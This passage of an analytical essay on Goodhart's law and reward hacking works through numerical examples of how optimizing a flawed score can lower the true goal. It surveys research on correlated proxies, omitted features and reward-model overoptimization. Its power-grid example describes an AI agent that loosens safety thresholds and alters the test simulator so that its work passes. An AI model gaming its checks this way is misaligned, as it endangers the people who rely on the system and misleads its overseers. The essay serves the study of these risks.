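The inequality compares the chosen option with the average of the options searched, and that average may be far from the present state of the world. For a chatbot choosing among its usual answers, the two are close, so little is lost. For a powerful system searching over everything it could do, most options may be far worse than leaving things alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead uses present-day performance as the baseline. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a score carrying too little information about the goal does worse than an uninformed policy that keeps performance at today's level. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than today.

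In the million-option example, suppose the average option is 10 points worse than doing nothing. With heavy-tailed errors, choosing the top-scoring option leaves the designer about 10 points worse off. With normal errors, the search still gains 3.4 points over the average option, so the designer ends up 6.6 points worse off.

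## What changes when a higher score tends to mean a worse outcome?

Errors unrelated to the goal can make a search useless, but on average they can't make its result worse than the baseline. A reader of Kwa and Thomas's forum post doubted that real errors are unrelated to the goal. She argued that an expert usually judges a research plan soundly, but that if the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion no longer tracks the plan's quality in the usual way, and the expert's errors stop resembling independent noise.

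When the proxy's errors can depend on the goal, selecting hard for a high score can lead to anything from unlimited gains in V to the worst attainable outcome. Some kinds of dependence are harmless, but a few make an indifferent search choose almost exactly what an enemy would.

### When the goal and the error both follow bell curves

Suppose V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and measure both from their averages, so that the baseline is 0. The covariance is negative if worse options tend to have larger errors. For jointly normal quantities, the expected V at a given score lies on a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since U = V + X, the covariance of V and U is a + c, and the variance of U is a + b + 2c. So

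E[V | U = u] = u × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so the goal falls by an average of a quarter of a unit for each extra unit of score. An option one unit worse than another has 1.5 units more error on average, so it scores half a unit higher.

| Covariance c (a = 1, b = 4) | Change in V per unit of score | Correlation of U and V |
|---|---|---|
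| +1 | +0.29 | +0.76 |
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| −1.9 | −0.75 | −0.82 |

The slope is negative only if c is below −a. The size of a covariance can't exceed √(ab), so this requires b > a, meaning that the error varies more than the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same slope but assume that the goal varies more, which guarantees a positive slope. Under their assumption, a negative covariance makes the slope steeper. If we swap the variances, so that a = 4 and b = 1, and keep c at −1.5, each extra unit of score brings an average of 1.25 more units of the goal. The error now tends to understate the best options, so an option with a high score is usually even better than its score suggests.

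With a million options and a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the top score is again about 6.9, but the winner's V averages −1.7, compared with +3.4 when the errors were independent and normal. The winner beats the baseline only about 3 percent of the time. An adversary who needs a score of at least 2 gets V down to about −4.7, close to the worst option in the set. So even here, where a higher score tends to mean a worse outcome, the indifferent optimizer does a bit more than a third of the possible damage. Larger searches lower V for both, and the ratio of the optimizer's damage to the adversary's approaches 0.35, the size of the correlation between score and goal.

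A designer could easily notice this problem in advance. The slope has the same sign as a + c, which is the covariance of score and goal over all options, so it is negative only if the score and the goal are already negatively correlated overall. If the designer checked the true value of 50 random options, the correlation would come out negative more than 99 percent of the time, and she could then pick the lowest score instead of the highest. (As with independent errors, checking only the top scorers would tell her little. Among options that score above 6, the correlation is only about −0.08.)

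With bell curves, a score that looks good in ordinary conditions stays good at the extreme. It can become harmful only if its relation to the goal changes there.

### How much an ordinary correlation guarantees

Designers usually choose a score because it tracks the goal in the situations they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal under a base policy but optimizing the proxy produces a worse result on the goal than the base policy does. In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the score is average speed. With a standard model of human driving as the base policy, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After the cars were trained on speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes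 became longer than under the base policy.

How bad could this get if the designer knows only the correlation? Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found an exact answer. Scale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call their correlation r. If a new policy has an average score of e, the lowest average V it could have is

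r × e − √(1 − r²) × √(D − e²).

D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much more often the new policy picks certain options than the base policy. For a policy that picks at random from the top fraction q of scores, D = 1/q − 1. The table applies the formula to normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9.

| Options selected | Average V if U and V are jointly normal | Lowest average V that r = 0.9 allows |
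|---|---|---|
| Top half | +0.72 | +0.46 |
| Top 10 percent | +1.58 | +0.52 |
| Top 1 percent | +2.40 | −1.8 |
| Top 0.1 percent | +3.03 | −10.7 |

A correlation of 0.9 guarantees that choosing among the top tenth of options improves the outcome, but not that choosing among the top hundredth does. The correlation is an average over all options, so a collapse in only one in a hundred hardly lowers it. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation sets no limit for options the base policy never picks.

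The last column gives the results if an adversary arranges the goal after seeing which options the search will select. The search itself is still indifferent, so these figures are the worst an indifferent search could produce, given the correlation. Nothing in the formula implies that such an arrangement is likely.

### Two ways for a good score to fail at the top

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which V falls to its minimum. The goal V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0 and low values are the most common. The error follows a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, and depends on V. In the simplest version, every error is at least 1, and an option with value v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x² − 1)). An option with V = 1 has practically no chance of an error above 10, but an option with V = 0.01 has a chance of about 37 percent. Very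 large errors therefore occur almost only in options with V near 0.

| Score threshold | Share of options that pass | Average V of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.003 |

Moderate selection works well because many options that score 4 or 5 do so because their V is high. But V is exponentially distributed and rarely reaches 10, so at higher thresholds nearly every option that passes does so because of a large error.

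Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the chance of an error above x is (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error, the average V above a high threshold m approaches (η/m)^(b−1). A larger b means a lighter tail, so lighter tails make V fall faster as the threshold rises, whereas with independent errors heavy tails were the danger. This is because the lighter the tail, the lower an option's V has to be to produce a given large error. The difference shrinks if one measures selection by rank instead of by score, since (η/m)^(b−1) is also approximately the share of options above m. If the top thousandth of options is far enough into the tail, its average V is about a thousandth, whatever b is.

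In this example, the indifferent optimizer and the hostile adversary also choose nearly the same thing. Among a million options, the highest-scoring option and the worst option each have a V of roughly a millionth, and about 55 percent of the time they are the same option. The search doesn't use V, but because of how the errors are distributed, finding the largest error amounts to finding the lowest V.

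The second case comes from a commenter's reply to a suggestion about Kwa and Thomas's theorems, that hard selection might keep raising V as long as the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. The commenter took a standard normal V and gave options with V between −1 and 1 a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. All other options had no error. If every option had such an error, average V would rise by 0.2 for each unit of score, without limit. Removing the error from the extreme options stops this rise, because an option without an error needs a V of 10 to score 10, and that is far rarer than an error of 9 or 10. Nearly every top scorer therefore has a V between −1 and 1.

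The commenter thought that V would return to 0 and the search would gain nothing. V actually approaches 1, because even within the middle group a better option needs a smaller error to pass. At a threshold of 10, an option with V = 1 is about 12 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. Still, measuring the best options more accurately can stop the gains. The unlimited gain under independence depended on the score overestimating good options by as much as it overestimated mediocre ones.

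A small change makes the commenter's harmless version harmful. If only options with V between −3 and −1 get the noisy errors and the rest get no error, the errors still average zero at every level of V, and the score has a correlation of 0.78 with the goal over all options. The options that pass have an average V of 1.5 at a threshold of 2, 0.5 at 3, and −1.0 at 4. At higher thresholds, the average stays below −1 and slowly approaches it. Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions has the same problem, because the estimates were least accurate for the worst actions.

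A designer gets little warning in either case, since V first rises under selection in both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways V can change as best-of-n selection considers more answers: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The curve can also turn more than once, although the paper's theorem rules this out. For example, let x be an answer's percentile on the score, from 0 to 1, and suppose that V = x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰/2. The average V is then 0.41 with one answer, 0.53 with three and 0.31 with about 55, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows. So a designer who sees V start to fall or recover can't be sure that the trend will continue.

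### When the highest score is also the worst option

A large error doesn't by itself make the two choices the same. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a score that overstates every option by the same amount, which leaves the ranking correct however large the error is. Wahi also separates three quantities that are easy to confuse: the largest gap between score and goal that any policy could produce, the gap at the policy with the highest score, and the largest fall in the goal along the way.

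The indifferent optimizer and the hostile adversary make the same choice exactly when the highest-scoring option also has the lowest V among the acceptable options, which are those that score at least the threshold c. Because V = U − X, the highest-scoring option's error must exceed that of every other acceptable option by at least as much as its score does. If it scores 2 points higher than another option, its error must be at least 2 points larger.

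The condition applies only to the top-scoring option. The other acceptable options can be in any order, and the score can be an excellent measure for everything below c.

Suppose the goal value V equals the score U for scores up to 3, and equals 6 − U for higher scores. A designer who has only seen scores below 3 would consider the measure perfect, but above 3 each extra point of score lowers V by one point. If scores go up to 10, the highest-scoring option has V = −4. If the minimum acceptable score is 0 or higher, that is also the lowest V available, so the indifferent optimizer and the adversary choose the same option.

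Whether an adversary and a proxy maximizer choose the same option also depends on the highest available score. If no option scores above 5, the top scorer has V = 1. An adversary with a threshold of 2 would also choose it, because every other acceptable option is better. With a threshold of 0.5, the adversary would choose an option that scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. In general, for a threshold c below 3, the two choose the same option once the highest available score reaches 6 − c.

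Real options with the same score differ in value. A model can represent this by spreading a thousand options evenly over scores from 0 to 10 and adding to each V a normal random amount with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 5, the top scorer still has an average V of −4, but the adversary can now reach a V of about −6.1. The adversary looks for an option with both a high score and a very negative random amount, whereas the indifferent optimizer takes whatever random amount comes with the top score.

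The gap of about 2 depends on the amount of noise and the number of options near the top, and it does not grow as the search reaches higher scores. If scores went up to 100, with options packed just as densely, the indifferent optimizer would get about −94 and the adversary about −96, so the difference between indifference and hostility would hardly matter. In the earlier bell-curve example, the variation around the line was large compared with the slope, so the adversary's outcome stayed much worse than the indifferent optimizer's however long the search went on.

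The condition is about the final choice, but training reaches that choice gradually. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes training that raises the probability of high-scoring outputs step by step. A bad output that scores higher than the best one can lead to reward hacking. A bad output that scores lower than the best one but above the current average can also slow progress, because training may move toward it first and stall there for a while. A designer who stopped training during the stall would get a poor output, even if the highest score belonged to an excellent one.

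### How much damage a small step does

Many searches improve one design by small steps instead of comparing finished options. Suppose the design has d adjustable settings. The gradient of the score is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest, and the gradient of the goal is the same for V. If the search takes a small step of length s along the score's gradient, V changes by

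s × (steepness of V) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A hostile adversary would step directly against the goal's gradient and change V by −s × (steepness of V). If the angle is 120 degrees, the score-maximizing step therefore does half as much damage as the adversary's. At 90 degrees it does none, and below 90 degrees it improves V. (A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, which is why the correlation of −0.35 told us what share of the possible damage the search did in the bell-curve example.)

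If the two gradients are unrelated, cos θ averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d = 10,000 settings, a step up the score typically changes V by about a hundredth as much as an adversary could with a step of the same length, and it is as likely to help as to harm. The more settings there are, the less harm an indifferent search typically does compared with an adversary.

Research on image classifiers supports this estimate. Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it, even when the network was robust to random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest change that alters the label to have the same effect, where d is the number of values in the image. The proof assumes that the boundary between two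 labels is nearly flat near the image. In one example, where √d was about 400, the random noise needed to make a network mistake a picture of a cauliflower for an artichoke was plainly visible.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied changes that are partly random and partly hostile. They chose a random set of m directions and let an adversary find the smallest harmful change using only those. The required size then falls to about √(d/m) times what an unrestricted adversary needs, where d is the total number of dimensions. An adversary confined to 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large. Across four network and dataset combinations, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the measured sizes were on average within 10 percent of the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended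 the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

The comparison with classifiers is limited because random noise is a single push in an arbitrary direction, while a search keeps moving in whatever direction raises the score. If that direction is consistently even slightly bad for V, 400 steps can do as much damage as an adversary does in one. The factor of √d also holds only if the gradients are unrelated. With a million settings, cos θ is typically about 0.001 by chance. If raising the score consistently tended to lower V, with a cosine of only −0.05, each step would do fifty times as much damage as a chance alignment of that size.

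The angle can also change during the search. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen even if the score and the goal are both linear. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees and nothing blocks the path, raising the score raises V. But when the search reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn and follow it, and the new direction may lower V.

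Suppose two settings, x and y, determine the score U = x + 3y and the outcome's value V = 2x − 0.5y, where x can range from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 10. The gradients of U and V are about 86 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the search raises x and y together until it reaches x = 1 and y = 3, where V is 0.5. After that it can only raise y, and V falls to −3 by the time y reaches 10. An adversary who could choose any point would set x to 0 and y to 10, for a V of −5.

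Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in 30,400 cases, using small simulated environments and randomly generated goals. The scores ranged from close copies of the goal to unrelated ones. V dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of cases, and drops were less likely when the angle was small. They measured the fall from the peak, so a drop doesn't mean V ended up below its starting level.

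The protection that high dimensions provide depends on V having a slope. If the design is already at a peak of V, the gradient is zero and every small step lowers V. The damage then depends on how sharply V curves in each direction. If it curves equally in all of them, a random step does exactly as much damage as an adversary's step of the same length, however many settings there are. If V is sensitive to only one of the d settings, a random step does on average 1/d of the adversary's damage. A well-tuned system with many settings that all matter is therefore little safer from random changes than from adversarial ones.

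## Why would a higher score come at the designer's expense?

In most of the examples so far, high scores went with bad outcomes only because someone made up numbers that worked that way. Scarcity is a reason to expect the same pattern in real life. Raising a score usually takes money, time, attention or materials, and an optimizer can often take these from something the score leaves out.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted.

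The remark is incomplete, because optimizing an objective gives no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect that objective, even indirectly, let alone to push it to a bad extreme. Competition for resources supplies the reason, since less of one thing then allows more of another.

### What happens to the features a score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of this competition.

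- The state of the world is a list of features, each of which the designer values. The goal V rises whenever any feature rises.
- A cost function also rises with every feature, and only states within a fixed budget are possible.
- Each feature has a lower bound.
- The score U depends on some of the features but not all, and rises with each one it includes.
- A robot starts from the present state and changes the world, staying within the budget, until the score is as high as it can go.

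They proved that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose the score has reached its maximum and some omitted feature is still above its bound. Lowering that feature slightly leaves the score unchanged and frees part of the budget. The robot can use the freed budget to increase a feature the score includes, which raises the score and contradicts the assumption that it was at its maximum.

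The robot removes the omitted features because they use resources. It would do the same if the designer didn't care about them, since V doesn't appear in this argument.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the score is the sum of those two.

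Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no feature can go below 0. V starts at 16. The robot first uses up the spare budget, which brings V to about 19.5. If it then cuts diversity and well-being equally, V reaches its maximum of 20 when all four features are at 5. After that, raising the score further lowers V, which ends at 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that V eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features they put in the score.

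### Two features and three choosers

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example, which makes it easy to compare an indifferent optimizer with an adversary. The world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and V = x + y. Neither can go below 0, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as much to produce as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the score is x alone. In the table, agents who need the designer's approval must also score at least 3.

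| Who chooses | x | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer who could measure V | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Indifferent optimizer | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Self-interested agent who profits from beauty, x ≥ 3 | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| Self-interested agent who keeps the unspent budget, x ≥ 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hostile adversary, x ≥ 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hostile adversary, no minimum score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that keeps whatever is left of the budget makes the same choice as the hostile adversary. It has nothing against happiness or beauty, but both use up resources it wants for itself, so it provides as little of them as it can. An agent that profits from beauty does almost as well for the designer as the designer could have done herself.

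The indifferent optimizer and the adversary both leave beauty at zero. They differ only in happiness, which the optimizer maximizes and the adversary keeps at the minimum that passes. In the general model too, once the optimizer has finished, its result is better than the adversary's only on the features included in the score, and the omitted features end up equally low.

So the damage depends on how much of the goal the score includes. If the designer cared only about beauty and used happiness as a stand-in because the two had usually gone together, V would equal y, and the optimizer would bring it to 0, the worst attainable outcome. Neth points out that the theorem covers this case, because its proof requires the score, but not V, to rise with the features the score includes. The case also suggests one reason why correlations break down under optimization. Two features may rise together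 while resources are plentiful, but once the budget is used up, increasing one requires reducing the other.

Whether the optimizer does any harm in the original example depends on where the world starts.

Suppose the optimizer starts at (3, 3), with V = 6. Unspent budget lets happiness (x) rise to 3.58 before beauty (y) has to fall, which brings V to 6.58. After that, each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. At (4, 2), V is back to 6. Gaining the last quarter unit of happiness requires giving up the remaining two units of beauty, and V ends at 4.25.

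If the world starts at (2, 2), where V = 4, the unspent budget is enough to raise x to 4 without changing y. V rises to 6 there and then falls along the same path to 4.25, which is still slightly higher than at the start.

If every combination of x and y is equally likely, the average V is about 3.8. Both results are higher than that, so in this example the optimizer always does better than a random draw. It does harm only compared with a world that was already well above average.

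### When is the loss certain?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how low V can go. It depends on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. This condition requires that, for every level of V, the states that are within the budget and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set when the lower bounds on features are ignored. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either outside the budget or below the given level of V.

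If the condition holds, then for any level of V, however low, the optimizer ends up at or below it as long as some omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition would hold. In Neth's example, happiness could never exceed 4.32 even with no floor under beauty, because 2^4.32 uses up the whole budget. When the floor drops from 0 to −5, the optimizer gains 0.07 units of happiness and the designer loses five units of beauty. The optimizer still lowers beauty to the floor, and would do the same if the floor were −50.

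Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The condition is too weak to guarantee harm. The world that starts at (2, 2) satisfies it and still ends up better off. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the lower bounds are low enough, and the real ones may not be.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every goal whose value has a lower bound. Suppose we replace V = x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The set of feasible states with value at least 0 then includes every feasible state, so it extends downward without limit and Compactness fails. Yet the designer's preferences are the same, and the optimizer still moves the world from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0). Since the designer's loss remains when Compactness fails, Compactness can't be what explains it.

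He proposes two other conditions.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state where V is as high as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today.

Together with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the score never gives the best outcome, though it can still give an improvement, as it does from (2, 2). Actual Balance implies that the final state is worse than the starting state. This condition holds at (3, 3), where the starting state has a V of 6 and the best state without beauty has 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the starting state has only 4. Actual Balance also requires less of the designer than Compactness, because she only has to rank states as better or worse, not assign them numbers.

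Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is supposed to prove, because the theorem already puts the omitted features at their minimum and the condition adds that such a world is worse than ours. Still, it turns a vague worry into a fairly concrete question of whether enough of what we measure could make up for losing all of an unmeasured feature.

Whether a higher score comes at the designer's expense depends on the budget and on whether one feature can replace another. In Neth's example, a budget of 65 instead of 20 would let the optimizer reach x = 6 with no beauty, which is as good as the start at (3, 3). With a larger budget, the designer would be better off than at the start. But if V were x multiplied by y, a world without beauty would be worth 0 however large the budget grew. A powerful optimizer that creates new resources therefore isn't necessarily bad for someone who cares about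 a sum, but the extra resources don't help someone whose values work more like a product.

### When what helps the score also helps the goal

The model's most questionable assumption is that improving any feature always uses up resources. This rules out cases where improving an omitted feature yields at least as much as it uses. A factory manager judged only on output may still look after the workers' health, because sick workers produce less.

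Changing Neth's budget slightly allows for this. Suppose beauty makes happiness cheaper, so that the limit becomes

2^(x − y/2) + 2^y ≤ 20.

The optimizer still maximizes only x, but it now keeps y at about 2.7 because cutting beauty any further would reduce the happiness it can achieve. It ends with x at 5.1 and V at 7.8, a clear improvement from (3, 3), though the best possible V is 8.4.

An adversary who needs x ≥ 3 still chooses (3, 0), which gives V = 3. Only someone who wants more happiness than the minimum has a reason to keep beauty for its usefulness. So when omitted features raise the score, the gap between indifference and hostility is much larger than in the original model.

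The protection lasts only while the feature is useful, and extends only to the level at which it is most useful. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes a similar point about trade. It divides the universe into regions and considers an agent whose objective doesn't depend on what happens in one of them. Some actions there may produce at least as many resources as they use, just as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. The agent loses nothing by taking such actions, and gains whenever it can use the surplus elsewhere. It will trade with the region's inhabitants, but only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force or other means.

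Even without such links between features, an optimizer might give the goal some weight of its own. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic model of employees with several tasks. In the adapted model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system's behavior gives weight λ to the score and 1 − λ to the designer's goal.

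Whenever λ is above 0, the system provably puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the best allocation would, though the loss can be small. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the system has 100 units of effort to divide between them, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose also that the score gives the measured quality the same weight as the designer does.

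| Weight on the score, λ | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

A system that gives the goal half the weight loses only about 5 percent of V. The pure optimizer at the bottom of the table loses 29 percent, while an adversary free to waste all the effort would bring V to 0. Wang and Huang also concede that the distortion is weaker when the same effort improves several qualities, for example when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They expect the distortion to persist as long as some unmeasured quality doesn't fully follow the measured ones.

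They are more pessimistic about AI systems that use many tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, ten tools give at least 55 qualities to evaluate and a hundred tools give 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks toward zero. How much this matters depends on whether the unchecked interactions are important and whether they compete with the checked ones for effort, neither of which can be determined from the count alone.

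### Floors and stopping points

The lower bounds in these models can represent constraints such as physical limits, laws and the designer's rules. Even an imperfect bound can help. If beauty can't fall below 2, the optimizer stops at (4, 2) with V = 6, which is no worse than the start at (3, 3). The same bound raises the adversary's result from 3 to 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the robot has to keep every omitted feature unchanged. Any gain in a suitably chosen score is then a gain in V. From (3, 3), this robot would stop at (3.58, 3), within 1 percent of the best possible result. But to impose such a floor, someone has to know which features matter and notice when they change, so the missing floors are likely to be for features nobody thought of. A designer who could identify and monitor every feature that matters could have put them all in the score.

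The first theorem also describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes to get there or what happens on the way. In Neth's example, (4, 2) already has 94 percent of the maximum score, and V there is still 6. A designer who stopped there would have lost nothing relative to (3, 3). Nearly all the damage comes from the last 6 percent of the score. Neth accepts that his results are about the long run, but thinks it would be foolish to count on never getting there.

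An optimizer is safer to run for a limited time if it wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first treat the optimizer as a black box and assume only that it raises the score. In the worst case, it raises the score slightly while destroying a huge amount of some feature the score omits, and this destruction benefits no one. The designer's only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

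They then assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted feature only when this helps the score. The designer can then use the robot safely for a while, provided she builds the score from the features that currently give her the most value for the budget they use. For example, suppose Neth's world starts at (1, 4), with very little happiness and a lot of beauty. Cutting y from 4 to 3 frees enough of the budget to raise x from 1 to 3.58, and V rises from 5 to 6.58. The indifferent robot damages beauty here as well, but the designer gains more from the added happiness than she loses in beauty.

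In principle the designer can keep changing the score as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this reaches the best possible state if each new score covers the features that currently give the most and the least value for the resources they use, and the robot leaves the other features unchanged. Neth replies that the designer would have to measure every feature at some point and know how much each one matters in every state, but she used a score because she couldn't do that. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better score. Even then, someone has to tell a real decline from a temporary one and work out whether the optimizer caused it.

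### Why blind changes tend to make a good world worse

Scarcity is one reason for pessimism. Another is that if people have already arranged the world to suit them, a large change that ignores what they value will probably make it worse, even if the change takes no resources from anything they care about.

The "already arranged" part is essential, because a storm is as likely to raise as to lower a quantity nobody has tried to influence, such as the number of pebbles on a beach that lie with their flatter side up. If storms usually lowered that number, they would usually raise the number of pebbles lying the other way, and there is no reason to expect either. A storm that hits a town usually makes things worse for the people there, because they had put the roofs where they wanted them.

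The size of the change also matters. Suppose the world has 100 features, each now one unit from its ideal value. Let V be minus the sum of the squared distances, so V is now −100 and would be 0 in a perfect world. Suppose all the features then change at once, in a direction unrelated to V.

| Total size of the change | Chance that V improves | Average change in V | Change in V if an adversary chose the direction |
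|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | −0.01 | −2.01 |
| 1 | 31% | −1 | −21 |
| 4 | 2% | −16 | −96 |
| 10 | less than one in a million | −100 | −300 |
| 40 | 0 | −1,600 | −2,400 |

As with small steps along a gradient, a blind change of size 0.1 does on average only about half a percent of the damage an adversary could do. A blind change of size 40 always hurts, and does two thirds of the damage an adversary could do. The last row corresponds to an optimizer that pursues a score unrelated to V and has enough power to transform the world.

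A bad starting point weakens the argument. If each feature were ten units from its ideal instead of one, a blind change of size 4 would have about a 42 percent chance of improving things. The argument also assumes that all features matter equally and all directions are equally likely. A score that contains some information about V would point the change in a better direction than chance would.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* formalizes the idea and illustrates it with robots. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over, leaving the world about as good as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange everything in view, probably leaving a world nothing like the one people want. This robot is dangerous because it is competent, even if it has no hostile intent. The paper separately considers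 a robot that deliberately maximizes the opposite of what people want, which typically produces much worse results. The paper sets the threshold for catastrophe above what the arbitrary maximizer achieves, so an outcome can count as catastrophic and still be far better than what an enemy would choose.

In a simplified version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that 1 percent of possible outcomes are safe, but 90 percent of the policies an agent might follow at random lead to safe ones, because most policies accomplish very little. An agent that picks a policy blindly is then safe 90 percent of the time. One that picks the best outcome according to an arbitrary objective is safe 1 percent of the time, and a hostile one never is. Almost all of the loss comes from replacing ineffective behavior with effective pursuit of the wrong thing. (There is hardly any room for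 hostility to make it worse, because this version doesn't distinguish between bad outcomes and terrible ones.)

The paper then derives the minimum number of bits the designer would have to give the agent to avoid this. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose the average value under an arbitrary objective is close to 0, so that the relevant term in the formula is 0.01, and the designer wants an average of at least 0.5. If any given outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. The paper's own illustration has the designer specify millions or billions of safe outcomes, at terabytes each, which amounts to assuming that safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

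The formula also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In practice, someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can guess that they would dislike the next. The paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but still assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. How much a designer has to specify depends largely on how far an agent can generalize from what she tells it, a question the paper mostly leaves to future work.

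Its power grid example doesn't depend on any of these numbers. A utility company has an AI agent maintain the grid's software and scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the system shuts down to prevent damage. The agent can reduce the count by loosening the thresholds, and it can keep passing the tests by changing the simulator. The score doesn't include the engineers' reason for setting the thresholds where they are, so the agent gives up the safety margin to reduce small outages and creates a serious risk of a very large one.

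## How far does the true goal fall in trained AI systems?

When developers train an AI system on a flawed score, the true goal V can end up above the baseline, back at it, below it, or near the worst attainable outcome. Experiments have produced the first three results. Researchers rarely test for the fourth because they would have to train a second system to minimize V.

For a trained system, the natural baseline is the V of the base policy.

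### The first curves

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how V changes as a language model is optimized against a reward model. They used one "gold standard" reward model in place of the true goal and trained other reward models to imitate it. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the score from the imitating model kept rising while the score from the gold standard peaked and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that this happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. The fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

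V can fall from a peak and still be above the baseline. This also applies to the drops that Karwowski and colleagues found in small simulated environments. They measured V on a scale from 0, for the worst possible policy, to 1, for the best, which is the right scale for comparing an indifferent optimizer with an adversary. But their figure of 19.3 percent includes every drop, however small, so it doesn't show how often V came close to 0.

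### Four systems trained without a restraint

Laidlaw and colleagues compared V with the base policy directly. They call a score an r-correlated proxy if

r = average of [(U − mean of U) / σ_U] × [(V − mean of V) / σ_V]

is positive, where σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of the score and the goal. All the averages are over the situations the base policy gets into and the actions it takes there.

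A score learned from data will usually qualify. If the score's average squared error is at most 10 percent of the variance of V under the base policy, r is provably at least 0.9.

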